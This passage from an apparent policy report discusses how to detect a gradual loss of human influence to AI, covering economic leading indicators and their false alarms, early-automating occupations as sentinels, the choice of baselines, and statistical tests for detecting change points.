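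The best-known leading indicator is the yield curve, which compares the interest rates on short-term and long-term government bonds. Long-term bonds usually pay more, and economists call the curve inverted when they pay less. This often happens when investors fear a recession and therefore expect the US central bank to cut interest rates. The economist Campbell Harvey documented the link with recessions in his 1986 dissertation, and told BNN Bloomberg in January 2023 that the indicator was "8 for 8" since 1968.

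By then the curve had inverted again, but no recession followed. Ten-year bonds paid less than two-year bonds from July 2022 until September 2024, according to BMO's *The Yield Curve… Again* (2024). They also paid less than three-month bills starting in mid-November 2022.

The Conference Board's leading index was also wrong at the same time. It combines ten series, including building permits, share prices, new orders and the yield curve, and usually turns about seven months before the economy. It signals a recession when it has fallen fast enough over six months and most of its components are weakening. *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (Ozyildirim, 2022) projected a recession beginning around the end of 2022 or early 2023. In September 2023, the Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* reported that the leading index had fallen for nearly a year and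 a half, but the coincident index was still rising. The Conference Board withdrew the signal in February 2024, because six of the ten components had improved. It reported that the signal stopped again in October, so the signal must have returned in between. The signal came back in June 2025, but this time the Conference Board said it did not expect a recession.

Some measures did better. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) describes a classifier, trained on data from 1947 to 2021, that put the probability of recession at essentially zero from 2022 through 2025. But it relies on GDP, which falls during a recession rather than before one, so its accuracy is little evidence of whether a reliable warning was possible.

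### Why the recession did not come

One explanation for the false alarm is that the economy had changed, as it had for inner tubes. Yardeni QuickTakes, a publication by investment analysts, noted that the Conference Board's index gives heavy weight to manufacturing, while consumers had shifted their spending from goods to services since mid-2022. Nationwide, a financial company, also pointed to distortions left by the pandemic.

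Another explanation is that the yield curve inverted for reasons unrelated to a recession. Engstrom and Sharpe warned of this in *(Don't Fear) The Yield Curve, Reprise* (March 2022), before the inversion. They argued that the curve mostly reflects what investors already expect, and that investors might expect lower interest rates simply because they expect inflation to fall. Economists at Goldman Sachs attributed much of the inversion to investors' belief that interest rates would return to their low pre-pandemic levels.

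The Chicago Fed's *Sources of Fluctuations in Short-Term Yields and Recession Probabilities* (2022) used a more detailed model, which separated expected inflation from how restrictive the Federal Reserve's policy was. It put the probability of a recession by 2023 at about 35 percent in its main scenario and close to 60 percent if policy tightened faster, with rates peaking at 5.1 percent. The Federal Reserve raised rates above 5 percent in 2023, but the economy kept growing. A single outcome cannot refute a 60 percent forecast, but an indicator can evidently be unreliable even when we understand why it moves.

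Harvey suspected from the start that the signal was false, partly because the yield curve had become so famous. He told WAMC's *Are we saying goodbye to the flawless record of this recession predictor* (2024) that companies cut investment early when they see an inversion, which slows growth but makes a serious recession less likely. This explanation is plausible but nearly impossible to check.

Explanations made before the outcome deserve more weight than those made after it. The economist Menzie Chinn found that adding the cost of servicing private debt to the yield curve would have given much lower odds of recession for 2022 to 2024. *Why has the inverted yield curve failed* (New Deal democrat, 2024), a blog post, warns against such "just so" indicators unless they come with a justification or a testable prediction. According to Fisher Investments, the Conference Board had similarly revised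 its index after it stayed mostly flat before the 2008 crisis. It added a measure of credit and recalculated past values, which made it look as if the new index would have signalled the crisis. Luck also contributed to the yield curve's record. The curve inverted in 2019 and a recession came in 2020, but Engstrom and Sharpe point out that the cause was a pandemic no bond investor had foreseen.

### Combining indicators

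Mitchell and Burns thought it unsafe to rely on one series or a few, and recommended using many that cover a wide range of business activity. The benefit depends on whether the indicators' errors are independent. If two indicators each give a false alarm 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will give one together only 1 percent of the time. If their errors always coincide, the figure stays at 10 percent, and the second indicator makes people more confident without giving them any new information.

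The same holds for averages. If *n* indicators have errors of equal variance σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

Averaging ten uncorrelated indicators cuts the variance to a tenth of a single indicator's. If the correlation between them is 0.5, averaging cuts it only to 55 percent, and adding more indicators cannot bring it below half.

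The components of the Conference Board's index shared causes in 2022 and 2023, although the Board describes them as "independent". Carson Group's *Leading Indicator Points to Recession, Ours Says the Opposite* counts 44 percent of the index as measures of business and manufacturing. It also traces two of the largest drags on the index, tight credit and the inverted yield curve, to the same interest rate rises by the Federal Reserve.

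Michaillat's unemployment and vacancy series come from separate surveys of households and employers, so an error in one is unlikely to recur in the other. Combining them gives a less noisy signal than unemployment alone, which the widely used Sahm rule relies on. The combination still wrongly signalled a recession in 2023 and 2024, because the slowdown really did raise unemployment and reduce vacancies. Using separate surveys protects against measurement errors, but not against false alarms caused by real changes that resemble the event an indicator is meant to detect.

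A composite of test scores, company surveys and sales of AI services would be a weak indicator of disempowerment, because a cheaper and better model would raise all three whether or not anyone lost influence. A better combination would measure different steps towards the harm and use separate sources, such as tests in which an outside auditor plants errors, payroll records of qualified staff, and court records of successful challenges. Even these could move together for reasons other than AI. A recession could lead a tax office to cut staff, overload its reviewers and leave workers too worried about their jobs to challenge anything. A drop in hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI could also result from either a recession or AI. Comparing similar offices that do and do not use AI would help to separate the two causes, because a recession would affect both groups.

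## Using early-automating occupations to anticipate wider change

AI reaches some occupations before others. Programmers and translators were using it daily when most judges and head teachers had barely tried it, so what happens to the first group may show what is coming for the second. Epidemiologists and ecologists call a group they monitor for early warning a *sentinel*. British coal miners carried canaries underground until the 1980s because carbon monoxide makes a small bird collapse well before it disables a man. Several US states regularly test the blood of outdoor chicken flocks for West Nile virus, which mosquitoes pass to both birds and people.

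A sentinel has to meet four conditions. It must encounter the hazard earlier than everyone else, or react to it faster. The hazard must affect the sentinel and everyone else by the same mechanism, as carbon monoxide does when it stops the blood of birds and miners from carrying oxygen. The response must be measurable, as when a bird falls off its perch. Finally, observers must know how the sentinel's response relates to later effects on everyone else, and how long the delay is. The physiologist John Scott Haldane worked this out for carbon monoxide by breathing it himself and comparing his symptoms with those of mice. Chickens used as sentinels for infection meet this last condition less well. In some places they have tested positive only after people fell ill, and infection in a flock is a poor guide to how many people will be infected.

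Occupations that automate early clearly meet the first condition, and governments already count the people who work in them. It is much less certain whether courts and ministries would change by the same mechanism, and after what delay.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) applies the idea to young American workers. The study, first published in August 2025 and updated a year later, uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to automation by language models. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19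 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15 percent.

Experienced workers in the same jobs show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. Total employment at these firms still grew by about 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Someone watching only the totals would have seen little, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample.

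The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate automating uses, which replace human work, from uses that assist it. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automating use, and this effect shrank steadily with age. There was no such decline with assisting use.

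In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) introduce "observed exposure", a measure designed to detect such effects before they become large. It combines what language models could do in an occupation with what people actually use them for, and gives automated uses more weight. They found no effect on unemployment among the most exposed workers, but did find a 14 percent relative decline in the rate at which young people start jobs in exposed occupations. They treat this decline cautiously because it is barely statistically significant and could reflect errors in survey answers. Unemployment figures may also miss some effects, since a graduate who cannot get a programming job and stays in a café job is not unemployed.

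### Why the national studies disagree

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported a similar split in permanent hiring in France in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the French central bank. Weeks later, however, Statistics Canada economists found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). In Canada, hiring of young people fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI.

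| Country | What the researchers counted | Jobs most open to AI | Jobs least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employees aged 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| France | Permanent hires aged 21–29, November 2022 to March 2026 | Down 28% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada | Hiring rate at ages 15–29, six months before November 2022 and before August 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

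The rows conflict partly because they measure different things. The American row counts people in jobs, while the other two count people starting them. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that departures from permanent jobs in France also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least. Firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms, so the 28 percent does not measure lost jobs. The French gap does narrow with age, as in the American data, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

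The Canadian result may partly reflect the age range. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the weakness in Canada's youth labour market since early 2023 was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20 percent by mid-2026. Teenagers often work in shops and restaurants, where exposure to AI is low, so including them could obscure an effect of AI on graduates. Separate hiring figures for people in their early twenties would test this. The Bank of Canada, also using Statistics Canada data, found that unemployed people's chances of getting work had fallen more in highly exposed occupations. However, it measured the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI can hardly explain all of it.

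Exposure measures differ too. The American ratings measure what language models could do, the French ones also account for physical presence and human contact, and the Canadian ones are meant to separate jobs that AI could replace from jobs it could assist. A translator would probably count as exposed under all of them, but a nurse or a teacher might be classified differently depending on the measure. Within the American data, the choice of measure makes little difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures, and employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by 10 to 13 percent on each.

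Interest rates are the most popular rival explanation, since the US central bank began raising them in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Yet the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity changes the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The control is imperfect because it relies on older rate changes that mainly affected the production of goods. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked, which supports the AI explanation.

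Firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, which had happened by late 2022, could be a reversal of the hiring boom. The remaining 17 took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference to the results.

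Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, from 18 to 9 points, and adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may affect occupations through education, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. If so, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

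The most serious weakness is that the gap nearly disappears in a more representative sample. The payroll records over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in those records but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, and the margin of error for the survey estimate includes zero. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring somewhere, but its effect on young Americans in general could be much smaller than the 19 percent figure suggests. According to the French Treasury paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), existing studies cannot establish AI's total effect on employment because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI remains modest.

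### Software development and the AI laboratories

Programming is the occupation where AI has taken over the most work. INSEE (2026), the French statistical office, describes a two-year downturn in programming employment during which the industry's value added rose in both France and the United States, which is roughly the pattern automation should produce. In Canada, though, the hiring rate in coding jobs exceeded 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, then fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent between 2022 and 2026. A Statistics Canada economist suspects that firms were correcting earlier over-hiring.

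The AI laboratories are further along in automating their work than other software companies, since AI now writes most of their code. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI each employed several times as many people at the end of 2025 as three years earlier, because demand for their products grew faster than the work needed for each product fell. Someone monitoring job counts would therefore have found nothing unusual at the organisations that delegated the most work to AI.

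Human review has changed more. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, most of whom thought they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Some worried about losing the skills they needed to check the AI. In March 2026, when the company released an AI tool that reviews code, it reported that output per engineer had grown by 200 percent in a year and that developers were skimming many changes. The share of proposed changes that received substantive comments rose from 16 percent before the company adopted the tool to 54 percent afterwards, though a person still had to approve each change.

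These figures probably mean that more errors came to light, but people did a smaller share of the checking. A person's approval means less if it relies on one AI system's review of another's work. Planting errors that both the tool and the programmer should catch, and recording who catches them, would show how much human approval still adds.

Formal authority has shifted least from people to AI. Executives and boards still decide which models to train and release, and they can overrule any AI system. But they base those decisions partly on safety tests, and AI presumably writes much of the code for those tests too. An executive who can refuse a release but cannot judge the evidence for it has less influence than their formal position suggests.

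Some of this should carry over to courts, schools and ministries, but probably more slowly. A programmer can run automatic tests on new code in seconds and restore the old version if they fail. Nobody can run such a test on a prison sentence, and an appeal takes months. Courts have reason to delegate more slowly because of this and because some laws reserve decisions for a judge. Once a court has delegated, though, the lack of quick tests makes poor review harder to notice. Software companies hear about broken products from their customers within days, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme issued unlawful debts for years.

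Schools also differ in that they need adults to look after children, however lesson planning and marking are done. The number of teachers could therefore stay the same while AI systems increasingly determine what pupils learn and what grades they get. Evidence from the laboratories may also give too favourable a picture of human control, because their staff build these systems and know their faults. A benefits clerk who disagrees with a system lacks that experience and knowledge.

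### Algorithmic trading as an older case

Stock markets went through a similar change a generation earlier, with much simpler software. In January 2005 the New York Stock Exchange, whose specialists still matched many orders by hand, handled about 79 percent of trading in the shares it listed. By October 2009 its share was 25 percent. Faster electronic competitors took much of the business, helped by new US rules that required brokers to respect the best available price. The rules protected only prices that a trader could get immediately and automatically, so markets that relied on people lost that protection unless they automated. Goldman Sachs had about 600 traders on its New York share-trading desk in 2000 and two in 2017.

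On 6 May 2010, an investment firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. According to a report by the two US market regulators, the firm had set the algorithm to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and traded them rapidly with one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, and some shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a cent. The index recovered most of its loss within minutes.

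The fall in the futures market ended after the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. That evening, people at the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 percent away from those shortly before the crash. Regulators took almost five months to publish their report explaining the event. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to the crash through fake orders, which the report had not mentioned.

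Regulators then introduced trading pauses for individual shares in 2010 and replaced them from 2013 with limits on how far a price can move within a few minutes. They also made brokers check orders against risk limits before sending them to an exchange. Since 2018 the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. These controls restored people's ability to set limits and stop the machines, although people did not go back to setting prices themselves. That ability was useful in March 2020, when falling prices halted the whole US market on four days.

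The right to stop a system is of little use to people who cannot tell what it is doing. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders. Knight's staff could have disconnected the software at any time, but they took about 45 minutes to find the problem, and the firm lost more than $440 million.

The trading case offers some encouragement about recovery, but a share price of one cent is obviously wrong, every trade leaves a record, and regulators already had legal power over the exchanges. A gradual loss of influence over a ministry would have no such obvious signal. The controls on trading also came after the crash, so they are not evidence that anyone would act on a warning.

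### Telling a sentinel from an exception

In 2010, share trading would have been a poor early indicator of wider automation. Computers had taken over most of it, but they did not take over most of the work of courts and ministries in the next decade, because that work did not consist of standard transactions with numerical results. Programming could also be a misleading indicator, because AI companies have unusually good data on code and strong commercial reasons to automate it.

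To test whether programming is a sentinel, researchers should predict which occupations will follow it before the data arrive. If it is, hiring of junior accountants and paralegals should fall once automated use of AI in their work reaches the level at which hiring of junior programmers fell. If use reaches that level and hiring doesn't fall within, say, two years, programming was probably an exception. If hiring falls in all three occupations at the same time, regardless of how much each uses AI, that would suggest a common cause such as a recession. Each occupation that follows would also help researchers estimate how far other occupations lag behind programming, which nobody yet knows.

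Countries can also be compared. The ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market* concentrates on the United States because its firms adopt AI early and its labour market is flexible, so effects should appear earlier there. If that is right, other countries should show the American pattern later, with a shorter delay where firms adopt AI faster. The French figures do not yet test this well, because strong job protection could also explain why hiring has changed in France while total employment has not.

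Even an occupation that reliably predicted wider job losses would only partly reveal a loss of influence. US agriculture employed around 40 percent of workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today, yet farmers still have enough political influence to secure large subsidies. Conversely, a judge who signs whatever an AI system drafts keeps their job and full salary. Anthropic (2026) uses unemployment as the main trigger in its policy framework, but warns that people may keep their jobs while pay, security and the quality of work decline. People can also lose control of decisions without losing their jobs, so monitors of an early-automating occupation need to record who can still find an error, overrule the system and do the work without it.

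Lower hiring of juniors is relevant to all of these. A profession that stops hiring beginners will eventually have nobody who can check the AI's work, even if its employment figures look healthy for many years.

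## Choosing a baseline that does not drift

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure employment in each occupation relative to its level in November 2022, so their figures depend on how normal that month was. Every indicator needs such a *baseline*, the past or hypothetical state against which people measure a change. Choosing one is especially hard when the loss is gradual, because people's idea of normal tends to shift with whatever they are watching.

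### How people lose track of a decline

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this problem in a 1995 essay. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the stocks of its early career as normal and measured losses from there. Stocks had shrunk further by the time the next generation started work, and it treated those smaller stocks as normal. Pauly called this *shifting baseline syndrome*, and it can lead a profession to overlook most of a century's decline even when it has recorded every year's catch.

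Pauly relied on anecdotes, but a survey of 108 fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California later supported the idea. Fish there had declined steeply over 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. Old fishers had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs, yet few young fishers knew that large fish had once been common.

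Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, looked for the same pattern in 73 studies of fish, wildlife, climate and pollution. In 55 of the 64 measures that pointed clearly one way, older people had the higher baseline. However, all the studies compared people of different ages at one time instead of following the same people, and studies that found no difference may have gone unpublished. Older people may also remember the past as better than it was. But when Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, compared 330 people's impressions of ten British bird species with long-term survey data, older people's impressions matched the data better. Pauly's claim that the syndrome affects professionals is less certain. Researchers interviewed 44 people who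 manage or monitor birds in England and found no significant effect of experience on their estimates of current, maximum or target numbers. This is mildly encouraging for official monitors, who usually have records to consult.

A person's sense of normal can also change within a few years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted weather posts by county and week, and compared places whose temperatures had changed by different amounts since the 1980s. People posted more when cold weather was colder than usual for the place and season, but no longer did so once the same unusual cold had returned for more than five years in a row. They seemed to judge the weather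 against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier. Unusual heat became unremarkable even faster, although that estimate is less precise.

People had stopped remarking on these temperatures but had not gotten used to them. After five to ten years of exposure, their posts about other subjects were still more negative in weeks with these temperatures. Moore and colleagues then applied the shifting baseline to high-emissions climate projections. Measured that way, American temperatures stay only slightly above normal throughout this century, and about a quarter of years are cooler than people would expect. A gradual handover of decisions is more like a slow change in temperature than like a storm or flood, which the researchers note may be harder to get used to.

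### A fixed date or a moving one

The simplest way to keep a baseline from drifting is to fix it to a past date. Governments usually measure global warming against the average for 1850 to 1900. The Paris Agreement refers only to "pre-industrial levels", and scientists settled on 1850 to 1900 partly because the main global temperature records begin then (Thorne, Nicklas and colleagues, 2026, *How well can we quantify when 1.5°C of global warming…*). People were already burning coal and clearing forests by 1850, so an earlier baseline would add about 0.1°C to estimated warming. But it would add even more uncertainty, because before 1850 almost all the weather stations on land were in Europe. The early nineteenth century was also unusually cold after a series of volcanic eruptions. Thorne and colleagues therefore recommend keeping 1850 to 1900, though they say it is probably not truly pre-industrial.

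Even a baseline with fixed dates shifts when researchers revise the data. An update to one major temperature record raised estimated warming since 1850–1900 by about 0.1°C. The update did not change how soon damage was expected, because scientists generally estimate damage relative to recent decades. In Thorne and colleagues' example, an impact expected at 0.90°C above the 1981–2010 average corresponds to 1.5°C above the 1850–1900 average in the old data and 1.61°C in the revised data. Anyone who sets an alarm threshold relative to a distant baseline has to recalculate it after such a revision.

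Weather services also use a moving baseline, because users such as electricity companies planning for peak demand need to know the present climate. Since 2015, the WMO has defined the standard "normal" as the average of the most recent 30-year period ending in a year divisible by ten. Each update makes recent warming look smaller. According to TEXMIN's *Change of reference period for climate data*, January 2021 was 0.43°C warmer than the 1981–2010 average but only 0.24°C warmer than the 1991–2020 average. Financial regulators similarly compare credit with a moving trend.

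A moving baseline can hide a steady decline. Suppose an index of people's influence starts at 100 and falls by 3 percent a year, and an alarm goes off when the index is 20 percent below its baseline. If the baseline is reset to the current level every year, each measured drop is only 3 percent, so the alarm never goes off.

| Year | Index | Drop from the start | Drop from five years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
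| 5 | 86 | 14% | 14% |
| 8 | 78 | 22% | 14% |
| 10 | 74 | 26% | 14% |
| 20 | 54 | 46% | 14% |

Against the fixed baseline, the alarm sounds in year eight. Against the moving one it never sounds, although people have lost nearly half their influence by year twenty. If the index falls by a share *r* each year, the drop over *w* years is

$$1-(1-r)^w$$

which doesn't depend on how long the decline has lasted. A five-year comparison reaches 20 percent only if the index falls by at least 4.4 percent a year. Lowering the alarm level to 10 percent would catch the decline in the table in year four, but would miss a decline of 2 percent a year, which halves the index in about 34 years.

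With a fixed baseline, the timing of the alarm depends heavily on the starting value. If the people who set up the index had recorded 90 instead of 100, the alarm would sound in year eleven, three years late. An average over several years is therefore a safer baseline than a single measurement.

### A minimum level or a modelled world

Neither kind of date shows how much loss is too much. Fisheries managers address that with a *limit reference point*, a condition they want to avoid. *Reference Points*, from the intergovernmental Pacific Community (SPC), gives the example of a stock so depleted that it produces too few young fish. A *target reference point* is a condition managers want, and it often reflects social and economic aims as well as biology. For a tax office, the limit might be the smallest number of auditors who could keep it running for a month without AI, and the target might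 include quick refunds.

A limit like this doesn't fall as people get used to having fewer auditors. But somebody has to determine the limit, and an office close to it has an incentive to argue for a lower one. Managers also often express fishing limits as a share of the unfished stock, which again requires choosing a baseline. Fisheries and Oceans Canada proposes that default guidance on limits should use estimates of unfished stocks, but acknowledges a gap in how to set limits when ocean conditions change. If warmer water reduces the number of young fish, a stock could fall below its old limit even if nobody fishes.

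One response is to estimate how many fish there would be today if nobody had fished. *Reference Point Definitions* (NEFMC, 2026), a workshop paper from New England's fishery council, calls this estimate "dynamic B0". It changes with ocean conditions, so comparing it with the actual stock helps to isolate the effect of fishing. Climate scientists make similar comparisons. *Importance of beginning industrial-era climate simulations in the eighteenth century* (Ballinger, Schurer and colleagues, 2026) compares climate model simulations with the human influences of 1750 and 1850. The 1850 simulation was 0.09°C warmer, an estimate of the early human warming that the usual baseline leaves out.

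A modelled world without AI would help separate the effects of AI from those of a recession or an ageing population. The 19 percent shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report is measured against a simple version of this baseline, in which less exposed occupations represent the world without AI. Nobody can observe how well they represent it. If graduates who can't get programming jobs work in cafés instead, AI raises employment in the comparison group and the shortfall looks larger than it is. As AI spreads, fewer occupations will remain unaffected enough to serve as a comparison. A modelled baseline is also a poor basis for an alarm, because it discounts any loss of influence that would have happened without AI, even though that loss also weakens people's control of their government.

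### Why late 2022 is a poor starting point

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a convenient baseline because the date is well known and monthly statistics exist on both sides of it. But *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found that workers' risk of claiming unemployment benefits in the most exposed groups of occupations began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT appeared. The paper estimated this risk for each group of occupations from American unemployment insurance records.

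Interest rates rose, the pandemic hiring boom ended, and a tax change in 2022 made American firms spread their deductions for software development, including developers' salaries, over five years. When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their model, exposed occupations seemed to face a large increase in risk after ChatGPT's release. When they allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently, that increase was no longer significant.

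Early 2022 was itself abnormal, because unemployment risk had just fallen to a low after its 2020 peak. The prospects of exposed workers have become much worse since that low, but are about the same as before the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, found young workers' relative employment in exposed jobs well below its pre-pandemic level. Both results could be right, because young people who never got a first job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance. Frank and colleagues therefore examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, and found that the graduates of 2021 and 2022 were getting fewer of the most exposed jobs before ChatGPT appeared. AI may have worsened the decline later, but it is unlikely to have started it.

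No other single date would mark a clear start to AI's effects either. Language models were improving before ChatGPT, and employers may change their plans because of what they expect AI to do. An average for 2015 to 2019 would at least avoid the pandemic and the hiring boom. It would include some earlier automation, such as algorithmic trading, much as the 1850 to 1900 climate baseline includes some early industry. But with an earlier baseline, more has changed since for reasons unrelated to AI, including the spread of remote work.

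### When survey answers adapt

Asking people whether they feel in control may not reveal a gradual loss of influence, because their idea of normal can change too. An auditor surveyed in 2030 may compare her job with what it was like in 2026. If her idea of normal adjusts as quickly as it does for the weather, she could report "enough" control every year while making fewer and fewer decisions. A colleague hired in 2029 may never have decided a case alone. The comparison with weather could be too pessimistic, since people may find losing a decision they used to make more memorable than a mild winter.

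Questions about specific events should drift less, such as how many cases someone decided last month without a recommendation from AI and how often they overruled one. Researchers can also give everyone the same short description of a fictional employee and ask how much control that employee has. If the ratings rise each year, respondents' standards have changed, and researchers can adjust respondents' answers about themselves. Moore and colleagues' results also suggest tracking people's moods, which continued to respond after people had stopped remarking on the cause.

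### The past is not always the right standard

A baseline can help measure change even if nobody wants to return to it. Governments measure warming against the 1850–1900 average, but they decided separately how much warming to tolerate.

Monitors should also report influence separately for each group, because people had very unequal shares of it before AI. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971, and in most companies a few executives still make decisions for everyone else. If AI helps tenants win disputes they used to lose, landlords' influence falls, and an index that gives landlords too much weight would record an overall loss of human influence. A group that started with little influence has little to lose, so a target is more useful for it than a percentage drop.

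People also want to delegate some tasks to AI. Few taxpayers would miss filling in their own returns, so an index that counted every form AI completes as lost influence would be meaningless. Monitors could ask people which decisions they want to keep before an office hands any over to AI, and save the answers. If monitors ask only afterwards, they can't easily tell people who wanted the change from people who have got used to it.

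### Fixing the baseline in advance

The people who run an index should publish its baseline and alarm level before they know which choices would set off the alarm. If they wait, a government that dislikes a warning can argue for a more flattering starting year. Some indicators will have no record from before AI. A tax office that never planted errors to test its reviewers cannot run that test for past years, but its old case files may show how often reviewers changed a colleague's decision. Climate scientists similarly used air temperatures recorded on ships to extend the global record back to 1781, with much larger errors in the early years.

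Monitors should also archive the raw data, the exact wording of questions and the rules for counting. Frank and colleagues needed more than published averages to check an apparent reversal in their results. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who entered exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer than their peers, whereas earlier graduates in such jobs had found work faster. But the data followed the recent graduates for less time than earlier ones. When the researchers counted only first jobs that began within 12 months, the 2023 graduates in exposed jobs had also found work faster than their peers. If a definition has to change, monitors can collect data under both the old and new versions for a year or two to see how much of any jump comes from the new definition.

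Finally, they should report every result against two references, one fixed and one moving. WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* (2021) explains that the organisation updates its 30-year normals for practical planning but keeps 1961–1990 for tracking long-term change. In the influence example, the alarm should depend on the fixed baseline, because only that comparison shows the accumulated loss. The moving baseline helps detect a change in the rate of decline. If the annual decline doubled to 6 percent after year twenty, the alarm would already have been sounding for over a decade and could not signal the change, but the five-year drop would pass 20 percent within three years.

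## Detecting a change in short and slow data series

Even with a baseline, monitors still have to tell a lasting change from ordinary noise. A *change point*, which economists also call a structural break, is the moment when a series begins to behave differently. A researcher with a complete series can look back and estimate whether and when it changed, but a monitor who receives one new figure a month or a year has to decide each time whether to raise an alarm. Waiting for more data makes that decision more reliable but reduces lead time.

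### Finding a break in a complete series

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, suits a researcher who suspects a break on a particular date. The researcher fits a model, such as a constant average or a trend line, to the whole series, and then fits it separately to the data before and after that date. Two separate fits always match the data at least as well as one, so the test measures whether they do so by more than chance would explain:

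$$F = \frac{(S - S_1 - S_2)/k}{(S_1 + S_2)/(n-2k)}$$

*S* is the sum of squared errors from the single fit, *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sums from the two separate fits, *k* is the number of parameters in the model, and *n* is the number of observations. A large *F* is evidence of a break.

The usual critical values for this test are valid only if the researcher chose the date without looking at the data. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock, which economists associate with a slowdown because they saw output slow down afterwards. They therefore cannot use the same figures to test whether the shock had an effect. Someone who picks November 2022 after seeing young programmers' employment fall has the same problem.

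The economist Richard Quandt suggested calculating the statistic for every possible date and using the largest value. But the largest of many values will often be high by chance, so it needs a higher critical value. For a model with one parameter, *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) gives a critical value of 12.16 at the 1 percent level, compared with 6.63 for a date chosen in advance. Researchers also usually exclude the first and last 15 percent of the series, where one of the two fits would have too little data. In ten years of monthly figures, that excludes any break date in the latest 18 months, the period that matters most for early warning.

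In small samples, even the higher bar can be too low. Hansen tested a model of US GDP on about 200 quarters of data and got a *p*-value of 0.008, which looks like strong evidence of a break. Hansen then used a bootstrap, which simulates many series with no break and counts how often they produce a test statistic at least as large as the real one. This happened 10.6 percent of the time, so the break was no longer significant. The best estimate of the break date was late 1980, but one standard method gave a 90 percent confidence interval of 1979 to 1982 and another gave 1981 to 2011. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, recommend always using a bootstrap.

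A long series may contain several breaks. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for finding them. For each number of breaks, an algorithm finds the dates that give the smallest total squared error. The researcher first tests whether there is any break, then whether two breaks fit significantly better than one, and so on until another break no longer improves the fit significantly. Each extra test adds another chance of a false result, so Boldea and Hall suggest a significance level of 1 percent for each test when allowing up to five breaks. This keeps the overall chance of a false result at or below 5 percent.

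### Raising an alarm as data arrive

Suppose a tax office plants errors in its audits every month and records what share its reviewers miss. The share normally averages 20 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A simple alarm that sounds when one month is three standard deviations above average, at 35 percent, would probably miss a lasting rise to 25 percent for years. A cumulative-sum chart, or *CUSUM*, adds up small deviations over time. After each new reading, the monitor calculates

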